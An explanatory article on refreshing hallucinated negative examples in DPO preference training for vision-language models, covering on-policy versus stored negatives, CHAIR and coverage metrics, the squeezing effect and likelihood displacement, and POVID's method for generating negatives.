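# Refreshing hallucinated negative examples during preference training

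## Hallucinations, preference pairs and the training loss

A language model hallucinates when its response contains something that the image, the source text or the facts do not support. Preference training is one way to reduce such errors. It takes two responses to the same prompt, one accurate and one hallucinated, and adjusts the model to make the accurate one more likely relative to the other. The accurate response is called the preferred response ("chosen" in many papers), and the hallucinated one is called the negative ("rejected" or "dispreferred").

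Developers usually collect the negatives once, before training, and reuse them unchanged. But the model's mistakes shift as its parameters change, so a negative that showed a common error at the start may become stale, meaning that it shows an error the model now seldom makes. Refreshing means generating new hallucinated responses from the current model, or a very recent copy, and training on those instead. Most direct tests of refreshing use vision-language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

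### A bench and a flute

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a simple example. A captioning model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph. Another model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. The two captions would make a preference pair, with the photograph and a request to describe it as the prompt, the shorter caption as the preferred response, and the caption with the bench as the negative.

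*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a factual error with a biography that calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a "renowned flutist". That biography is the negative, and the preferred response is another biography of Ma with a smaller share of false claims, such as one that names the right instrument. Tian and colleagues build such pairs automatically. They sample several responses to a prompt, split each into single claims, check every claim against Wikipedia, and prefer the response in each pair with the higher share of supported claims. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, minus any ties. The preferred biography may still contain errors, whereas the caption without the bench contains none.

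### The DPO loss

Most of this work trains with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to that problem has a closed form: each response's starting probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then normalised. Turned around, the formula gives the reward of a response in terms of the probabilities alone, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. What remains is

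$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

where

- $x$ is the prompt, including the image if there is one, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the negative.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it.
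- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, seen as a probability distribution over responses. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words).
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen or slowly updated copy against which the loss measures change. It is normally the model as it was before preference training.
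- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. It is 2 if the policy gives the response $y$ twice the probability that the reference model does.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. A value of 0.1 is common.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The expression inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward margin. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ the implicit reward of a response, and the margin is the difference between the two rewards in a pair:

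$$
m = \hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)
$$

The margin is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the negative, relative to the reference model and scaled by $\beta$. At the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the negative, with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

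Each update pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the negative down, scaling both pushes by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start, close to 1 for a pair that the policy orders badly wrong, and close to 0 for a pair with a large positive margin. At a margin of 3 it is about 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. With $\beta = 0.1$, that margin needs a combined log-probability shift of 30, summed over the tokens of both responses. Two responses of 150 tokens each reach it if the average token gains 0.1 in the preferred response and loses 0.1 in the negative.

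The margin therefore roughly indicates how much the model can still learn from a pair. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, interpret a large positive margin as a sign that the model has mastered the pair and a margin near zero as a sign that it remains uncertain. A large negative margin may mean a hard case or a wrong label. All of these interpretations need caution because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A margin can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the negative's likelihood falls faster.

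### When the responses come into being

The formula doesn't specify where $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from. In the process Rafailov and colleagues outlined, the reference model generates both responses and people label them, but they noted that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) place the options on a single scale, using $s$ for the number of training updates between successive copies of the policy's weights into the generator. For negatives, $s$ is the refresh interval.

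| Regime | Source of the responses | Refresh interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Any model or person, once, before training | Infinite |
| Iterative | The latest policy, after each full round of training on the dataset | One round, often hundreds of updates |
| Semi-online | A copy of the policy, renewed every few updates | 5, 10 or 100 in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Online | The current policy, at every update | 1 |

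One pass through a dataset of 8,730 pairs, at 16 pairs per update, takes about 546 updates. If an iterative method generates new responses only after each pass, then by the end of a pass it is training on responses the model generated more than 500 updates earlier.

Preference data can be offline even if it comes from the model being trained, for example when a developer has the model generate responses the day before training and stores them. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) make this point about vision-language models in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, explaining that stored samples don't reflect how the model changes afterwards.

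"Online" and "offline" have no unified definition in this field, according to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). The survey distinguishes them by whether feedback arrives in real time, but it mentions studies that count even reinforcement learning as offline if the reward model stays fixed. The table goes by when a response was generated, because that matters more for the staleness of negatives than when the feedback was given.

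### Two meanings of "on-policy"

The term "on-policy" is more confusing because it has two definitions, which refer to different models. In the usual sense, which comes from reinforcement learning, a response is on-policy if the current policy generated it. Yu and colleagues use the term this way when they collect new responses from the updated model after each round, and so does *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a study of text models. Strictly, a response is no longer on-policy after the next update.

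Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, acknowledge that sense of "on-policy" but adopt another. They call a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and image $\mathbf{m}$ on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x, \mathbf{m}) > \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. They justify this by saying that fine-tuning does not change a model's sampling probabilities very much. Their main concern also explains the definition, since they want to rule out preferred responses, such as corrections by a stronger model, that the reference model would almost never produce and that DPO therefore struggles to teach. The threshold must be tiny for long answers, because a description of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of around $10^{-30}$.

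A response can pass this second test and still be stale. For example, the reference model might put a bench in three of every ten descriptions of the woman with the phone, while the policy, after some training, does so only once in a thousand. The caption with the bench is still as probable under the frozen reference model as it was at the start, so it remains on-policy in Yang and colleagues' sense, but it is out of date as an example of what the policy now gets wrong. Evidence that on-policy data beat off-policy data may therefore not support refreshing, depending on which definition of "on-policy" the experiment used.

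### Measures of hallucination

The most common measure for images is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two versions:

$$
\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad
\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}
$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), one of which is absent from the image, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33. The original version of CHAIR covers 80 types of object in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. It counts an object as present if either the image labels or the human-written captions include it.

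Later benchmarks adapted these ratios. In Object HalBench, models describe images in detail. *RLHF-V* (2023) defines the benchmark's response-level hallucination rate as the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, among those that mention any MSCOCO object. AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), uses 1,004 hand-annotated images and reports four figures for open descriptions. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. Cover, or object coverage, is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions. Hal is the share of responses with any hallucinated object, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely mistakes for that image. In MMHal-Bench, models answer questions about images, and a strong model grades the answers. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) computes its hallucination rate as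 the share of answers graded below 3.

CHAIR scores from different benchmarks are not always comparable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that AMBER computes CHAIR for each response and then averages, while the MSCOCO version pools all objects first. If one response mentions two objects, one of them absent from the image, and another mentions eight objects, all present, the AMBER method gives 25% and pooling gives 10%. Different measures can also rank the same models differently. In the 2023 results of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5) but hallucinated in more of its responses (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of each image (67.1% against 49.4%), and a description that mentions more objects has more chances to contain at least one error.

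For long factual text, the corresponding measure is factual precision. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a response into atomic facts, each a single piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen source such as Wikipedia supports.

A model can improve both its CHAIR score and its factual precision by saying less. Suppose an image contains ten objects and a description names eight, six of them correctly. CHAIR is 25% and coverage is 60%. If the model learns to name only the three most obvious objects, CHAIR drops to zero and coverage to 30%, even though the model recognizes objects no better than before. *FActScore* warns of the same problem with text that contains fewer facts, so *Factuality on Demand* (2026) reports the number of facts alongside the share that are correct.

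Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately did not count omissions, since a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything. That was reasonable for one-sentence captions but is less so for prompts that ask for a detailed description. In *OViP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) even call omission a form of hallucination. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model used throughout this literature, and found that the version Yang and colleagues had trained cut AMBER's CHAIR from 7.1 to 2.4 but also lowered coverage from 50.0 to 45.2. To balance the two, Liu and colleagues compute an F1 score, the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are actually in the image. The trained model scored 61.8, worse than the original's 65.0. They also rescale a trained model's gains over the original on five benchmarks and add them up into a Hallucination Reduction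 Index (HRI).

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call the pattern "risk suppression". They tested six methods that change how a model selects words without preference training, using three 7-billion-parameter models. Hallucination and object recall tended to fall together (a correlation of 0.73), although two of the six methods reduced hallucination while maintaining recall. In preference training, a lower CHAIR score therefore means little unless coverage is also reported.

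### POVID's statement of the problem

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for refreshing negatives in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. Their method, POVID, uses existing correct answers as the preferred responses. Some of the negatives are fixed before training, when GPT-4V rewrites a correct answer to include plausible errors, such as giving two men in a small boat fishing poles they do not have. These errors are GPT-4V's guesses at what a model might get wrong. To capture the model's own errors, Zhou and colleagues also have the policy generate negatives from a noisy version of the image during training. They argue that these negatives must be generated in real time because the model's hallucination patterns "evolve during the training process".

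That sentence contains two claims: that a model's own errors are better targets than errors somebody else invented, and that the errors must be recent. The POVID experiments address the first claim by comparing the GPT-4V negatives, the noisy-image negatives and the combination. They do not compare noisy-image negatives from the current policy with a stored set generated by the same model before training, so the need for recent errors is an assumption of the method.

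## Why a fixed negative example loses its value

A fixed negative can lose its value in three ways. It becomes redundant if the model stops making the error shown in the example. A stored set of negatives can also miss errors that have become common since it was collected. Finally, continuing to train against a response that the model already gives very little probability may do harm, because the probability removed from that response has to move to others. The DPO loss alone can explain redundancy and missed errors. The argument for harm also depends on how language models turn scores into probabilities, and most of the evidence for it comes from text models of 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, in experiments that did not measure hallucination.

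### How strongly DPO pushes on a pair

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of the margin:

$$
\nabla_\theta m = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]
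$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]
$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, and $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. It helps to write the margin in a slightly different order:

$$
m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]
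$$

The weight depends on how far the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has moved from its value under the reference model, not on how often the policy now produces the negative. Two pairs with a margin of 0.4 get the same weight, even if the policy still produces one pair's negative half the time and the other's once in a billion answers.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the sigmoid factor reduces the push on pairs that the policy already separates well. But this damping can be slow, and the bracketed term does not shrink as the error becomes rare. If the model picks one answer from a short list, the derivative of the negative's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the negative's probability, so the derivative is largest when $p$ is close to zero.

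When the current policy generates the negatives, each error appears in them about as often as the policy makes it, so an error the model stops making also disappears from the training data. In a fixed dataset, each error stays as frequent as it was when the data was collected.

### Four possible answers

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, C, and three hallucinated ones, A, B and D. The model gives each answer a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At the start, C has a probability of 0.30, A 0.50, B 0.15 and D 0.05.

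Next, the model trains on the pair C over A. If the four logits can move independently, every update raises C's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the result after C's logit has risen by 2 and A's has fallen by 2. Its last row, for a pair with an invented negative, is discussed below.

| | C (correct) | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
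| After training on C over A | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| After training on C over an invented negative | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A's share of the model's wrong answers has fallen from 71% to 25%, and B is now the main error, at 56%. Yet with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is only $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$, so the sigmoid factor that weights the pair has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40. The pair has lost a fifth of its weight even though A has lost about 95% of its probability. By the time the margin reaches 3 and the weight falls to a tenth of its initial value, A's probability is around $10^{-13}$.

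With a larger $\beta$, the pair loses its influence on training sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change in the logits gives a margin of 2 and a sigmoid factor of 0.12. But a larger $\beta$ also holds the policy closer to the reference model on every other pair.

Suppose further training raises C's logit by another 1 and lowers the negative's by another 1. The total probability of a wrong answer drops from 10.8% to 3.6% if the negative is still A, and to 2.8% if it is B. Switching to B helps, but most of the improvement comes from raising C, which both pairs do. In this example, training with the redundant negative still works but is less efficient.

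A stored dataset would also rarely contain only one pair. If a developer had sampled many wrong answers from the model before training, about 71% would be A, 21% B and 7% D. The data would therefore include B, but at well under half of its current share of the errors.

Something similar happens in real training runs. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small text model, on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences between assistant replies. Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected replies by 26.35 on average, which corresponds to dividing a reply's probability by almost 300 billion. The log-probability gap between preferred and rejected replies widened by 14.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with that average gap would still have a sigmoid factor of 0.19, more than a third of its initial value.

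These figures describe only exact wordings, and the policy can keep making an error after it stops using the stored wording. It may almost never repeat a stored caption word for word and still hallucinate a bench in other descriptions. Ren and Sutherland measured how training affects other wordings by having ChatGPT rephrase the rejected responses in their data. The rephrasings also lost probability during DPO, but more slowly than the originals. A low probability for the stored text is therefore weak evidence that the negative is stale. Checking this requires sampling new responses and counting how often the error occurs.

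### Errors that the dataset does not contain

The preference for C over A carries no information about whether B or D is worse, so training on it never changes the odds between them. B stays three times as likely as D, and both become rarer only because C takes up more of the probability.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this. The DPO loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset, so a policy can minimise the loss however it distributes the remaining probability. In the four-answer example, the loss for preferring C over A depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy with C at 0.45, A at 0.014 and B at 0.50 would have the same loss as the trained policy in the table, although it would hallucinate B half the time.

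Gradient descent does not usually reach such an extreme solution, because it starts from a sensible model and moves in small steps. Kim and colleagues also conclude that a single step leaves responses outside the dataset unchanged, but their analysis assumes that each response can be adjusted separately. In a real model, responses share parameters. When the researchers trained on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. Training against a bench might therefore also suppress an invented chair, but the loss does not guarantee this.

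A negative that the model didn't generate can miss the model's errors from the first update. Suppose a stronger model writes a fifth answer, E, to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001 (taken from D, which now starts at 0.049). After training on C over E until C's logit has risen by 2 and E's has fallen by 2, the model still answers A 17% of the time, compared with 3% when A was the negative. A still makes up 71% of wrong answers, as it did before training. The margin is 0.4 and the sigmoid factor is 0.40, the same as for C over A, so the two training curves would look identical.

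POVID's negatives from GPT-4V carry this risk. If the model being trained would rarely have said that the two men in the boat had fishing poles, teaching it not to say so does little about the objects it does invent. An invented negative can still be of some use. In the example, A fell from 0.50 to 0.17, but only because training raised the correct answer.

### A proof that does not hold

In Remark 4.1, Yu and colleagues try to prove a stronger claim about dominant hallucinations. When the model chooses the next token, $h$ is the hallucinated token with the highest probability, $y$ is the token that training aims for, and $c$ is any other token that would not be a hallucination. They claim that with off-policy data the gap $p_h - p_c$ never shrinks. If that were true, training on off-policy data would leave the dominant hallucination at least as far ahead of $c$ as before.

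The proof has a sign error at the end. It models ordinary cross-entropy training on the target $y$, in which a small step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of every other token $k$ by

$$
\Delta p_k = -\,\varepsilon\, p_k\,(p_k - f), \qquad f = \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y
$$

With $g(p) = p\,(p-f)$, the gap between $h$ and $c$ changes by $-\varepsilon\,[g(p_h) - g(p_c)]$. Yu and colleagues show correctly that $g(p_h) \ge g(p_c)$, which means the gap shrinks or stays the same. But they conclude in their last line that it grows or stays the same. The same step appears in the supplement to the published conference version.

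A numerical check confirms the problem. If the target has probability 0.2, the hallucinated token 0.6 and the third token 0.2, then $f = 0.44 - 0.2 = 0.24$, $g(0.6) = 0.216$ and $g(0.2) = -0.008$, so the gap changes by $-0.224\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap falls from 0.400 to about 0.378.

The weaker claim that $h$ stays ahead of $c$ still holds as long as the steps are small, although the gap between them can shrink. This claim does not apply to the target, which the remark excludes. In the numerical example, one large step (raising the target's logit by 0.8 and lowering the others by 0.6 and 0.2) brings the target's probability to 0.47 and the hallucinated token's to 0.35, so the correct token is now the most likely.

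The weaker statement also fails to distinguish on-policy from off-policy data. Its derivation doesn't depend on where the target token came from, so it would apply equally to a token the policy had just generated. It also includes no negative, whereas DPO always has one. Using the dominant error as the negative can change the order, as it did when training on C over A put A behind B, but using another answer, such as the invented E, leaves the ratio of A to B at 3.3 to 1. This is close to the point Yu and colleagues wanted to make, but it concerns which error the negative shows, and a stored negative that shows A can change the order as well as a fresh one can. Their experimental results do not depend on the proof.

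### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland argue that a badly chosen negative can make the model worse, rather than just failing to improve it. They attribute the damage to the part of the update that lowers the negative's probability.

Consider that half alone, again for a choice among a few answers. A step of size $s$ against the negative $l$ changes the logits by

$$
\Delta z_l = -\,s\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other answer } i
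$$

Each of the other answers gains in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely one gains most. Ren and Sutherland prove that in this setting the negative always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. The answers in between may gain or lose. They tend to lose when the model concentrates its probability on a few options or when the negative was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability towards the most likely answer the squeezing effect.

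In the four-answer example, the effect of an update depends on which error the negative contains. A step of size 1 against A, the model's most common hallucination, lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.32 when the update includes no preferred answer. The correct answer C gains most, rising from 0.30 to 0.43. The same step against E, an invented answer the model hardly ever produces, instead raises A from 0.50 to 0.57. C falls from 0.30 to 0.28, and B from 0.15 to 0.12.

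Ren and Sutherland found the same contrast in a simulation with 50 classes, seven of which held most of the probability. A step that pushed down the most likely class moved its probability to the other likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. A step that pushed down a class with probability about $10^{-5}$ sharply raised the most likely class and lowered all the others, even those that had been fairly likely. They regard the first case as a model of on-policy DPO and the second as a model of off-policy DPO. A fixed negative can move from the first case to the second during training because each push makes it less likely.

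They then looked for the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. At regular intervals they measured the log-probability of many kinds of response to the same prompts, from rephrasings of the preferred response to unrelated English sentences. Almost all of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the preferred response one token at a time and added up the log-probabilities of the highest-ranked next token at each step. That sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the log-probability of those responses from −130 to −90. The model was becoming much more confident in its highest-ranked continuations, whether or not they were good.

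That measurement shows squeezing but doesn't prove that unlikely negatives caused it. A better test changes how likely the negatives are while keeping their text the same. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both responses in each pair, which raised the probability of the negatives, and then ran DPO as usual. The model's most likely continuations then gained less probability, and other responses lost less. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on the preferred responses, and ChatGPT preferred its answers in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

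Mouiche and Bahi obtained a more mixed result with the same remedy. On Pythia-410M, the extra fine-tuning reduced the drop in log-probability for unrelated responses from 27.55 to 20.27, but preferred responses still fell by 12.20, no better than the 11.90 under ordinary DPO. They recommend using one of several losses that weaken the push on a negative once the policy gives it very little probability.

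For models that process images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing to "easy" negatives, which the model already separates well from the preferred response. The loss on these pairs is small, but according to the paper's analysis, the sigmoid factor often fails to suppress their gradient. The four-answer example showed the same slow damping, and here it leads to harmful squeezing.

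### Why the simple pair showed no squeezing

When the example trained on C over A or C over E, the logits of the other answers never moved. The two halves of the DPO update had cancelled. In logits, the push towards C is $e_C - p$ and the push away from A is $-(e_A - p)$, where $p$ is the vector of all probabilities and $e_C$ is a vector with 1 at C and 0 elsewhere. The sum is

$$
(e_C - p) - (e_A - p) = e_C - e_A
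$$

The terms that would have raised the favourite cancel out. Ren and Sutherland note that this happens only when both pushes act in the same context. Long responses share a context only until they diverge.

Suppose a preferred caption ends after "A woman talking on a cell phone" and the negative continues with "while sitting on a bench". The shared words cancel. At the next position, where both captions still have the same context, the update favours ending the sentence over "while". But after "while sitting on a", the update lowers the probability of "bench" with no preferred word at that position to raise. The probability has to go to other words, most of it to whichever word the model ranks next. That might be "chair", which is also absent from the photograph. Because all positions share parameters, an update there can also change the probabilities of words in the preferred caption.

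### Likelihood displacement

Even preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The ordinary DPO run that Mouiche and Bahi report is an example.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon and attributes it to negative updates that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. The distinction is still useful because displacement describes what happens to the preferred response, while squeezing describes where the probability goes. Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to an equally good response, such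 as a rewording of the same correct caption. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the responses that gain probability are much worse.

They showed that catastrophic cases occur even with one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a text model with a billion parameters, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

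The cancellation above does not prevent displacement in these cases, even though they are single choices, because the logits of a real model are not independent. The model computes each logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the context, and the token's output vector. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never", which raises the logit of every token whose output vector points that way. Since the two words are close in meaning, subtracting their vectors removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can raise the logit of "Yes". The four-answer example avoids displacement because it assumes a single choice and logits that move independently.

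For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much a pair contributes to displacement. They add up the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, giving $H_w$, and do the same for the negative, giving $H_l$. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$
\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2
$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair more similarly. In one experiment, training was run separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the CHES ranking. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in groups at the low end.

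This could be a problem for hallucination data, which is commonly made by changing one object in an otherwise correct description, because the model may well represent the two texts very similarly. However, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. A developer would therefore have to compute the score with the model in question and recompute it as the model changes.

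### What fresh negatives leave unsolved

Displacement can occur even when negatives are sampled from the policy, so unlikely negatives are not its only cause. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses had been refusals, so the negative was a good answer that closely resembled the preferred one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

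The researchers generated their negatives once and stored them, so the negatives were fresh only at the start. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps sampling during training. GRPO has the current model generate several responses to a prompt, then makes the better-than-average ones more likely and the others less likely. They applied it to mathematics problems with text models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of a single update, they reset the model before each problem, sampled eight solutions and took one training step. On some problems the correct solutions gained almost no probability or even lost some, although the model had generated every negative just before the update.

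Removing the negatives from the update generally let correct solutions gain far more probability. But a model trained that way throughout scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with negatives, so the negatives contributed something the preferred responses could not replace. The smallest gains tended to come on problems where a wrong solution was nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in such a solution, including the steps it shares with correct ones. A hallucinated description is usually similar, with one invented object among several real ones, even when it is sampled from the current policy.

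## Drawing hallucinated responses from the current model

Developers can obtain hallucinated responses in four main ways. They can have another model insert errors into a correct answer, or reuse recorded mistakes from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). They can also have the current policy answer the prompt, either normally or with part of the evidence hidden so that it has to guess.

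| Source of the negative | Example | Match with the policy's present errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another model edits a correct answer | POVID, first stage | A guess that may miss them from the start |
| An earlier checkpoint answers | Yang and colleagues | Good at the time of recording, worse as training continues |
| The current policy answers with evidence hidden | POVID, second stage | Recent, but the policy may not make the same error with the full image |
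| The current policy answers normally | OViP | Close, since common errors appear often and rare ones seldom |

### Injected and recorded errors

Yang and colleagues divide preference datasets for vision-language models into three classes. In hallucination injection, the preferred response is a ground-truth answer and the negative is the same answer with errors added. In hallucination recognition, the initial model answers, a person or a stronger model corrects the mistakes, and the corrected version becomes the preferred response. In self-evolution, the initial model writes both responses and a judge prefers the one with fewer hallucinations.

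One objection to injection is that the errors do not come from the model. Training on them raises the probability of the correct answer, but it does not identify the model's own hallucinations or reduce them much. Recognition's weakness is that the model would rarely have written the preferred response itself. Self-evolution avoids both problems, but the preferred response may also contain hallucinations.

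This classification considers the source of each response but not when it was written. Recognition takes its negatives from the initial model, so they can go stale. In the method that Yang and colleagues propose, LLaVA-1.5-7B first writes responses, and GPT-4V corrects them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected and ground-truth answers then lowers the share of AMBER responses with a hallucinated object from 34.7% to 23.2% before DPO begins. DPO runs for four passes with negatives that the model wrote before the fine-tuning, so some of them probably show errors that the model had already stopped making by the first DPO update.

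Amirloo and colleagues found another sign that injected errors can cause problems. They trained a reward model, based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, to tell preferred from rejected responses in POVID's data. It chose correctly in 99% of held-out POVID pairs but in only 24% of pairs from RLHF-V, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In RLHF-V, the rejected response is a model's original output, and the preferred response is a human correction of it. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to prefer the unedited text in each pair, which is the preferred response in POVID but the rejected one in RLHF-V.

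Injected errors are still useful. When Zhou and colleagues trained only with GPT-4V's errors, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 66.8% to 39.6%, compared with 50.4% when they used only errors from noisy images. The comparison may not be even, since POVID's standard recipe uses three training passes with GPT-4V's errors and one with errors from noisy images.

### How POVID generates negatives

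Only the first stage of POVID is injection, although Yang and colleagues class the whole method that way. For this stage, Zhou and colleagues drew 17,000 random examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which LLaVA's developers had already used for fine-tuning. In captions, GPT-4V added objects that often occur alongside those in the image, changed the relationships between objects, or altered attributes such as colour. In answers that involve reasoning, it corrupted the reasoning and changed the conclusion where necessary. For example, the original answer to a question about whether a person is standing next to water was yes, with a description of a lake at sunset. GPT-4V changed the answer to no and placed the man on an ice field.

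The second stage generates a new negative during training, in three steps.

1. The program adds random noise to the image $v$. After $k$ noise steps, the image is

$$
v_k = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; v + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon
$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\xi_k$ is a number that falls from near 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. At $\bar\xi_k = 0.25$, for example, the program halves the original pixel values and adds noise scaled by 0.87.

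2. At each position $i$, the current policy reads the noisy image and the preferred response up to that point, and picks its most likely next token:

$$
y^{n}_{l,i} = \arg\max_{t}\; \pi_\theta\big(t \mid x^n,\, y_{w,<i}\big)
$$

Here $x^n$ is the prompt with the noisy image, and $y_{w,<i}$ is the part of the preferred response before position $i$.

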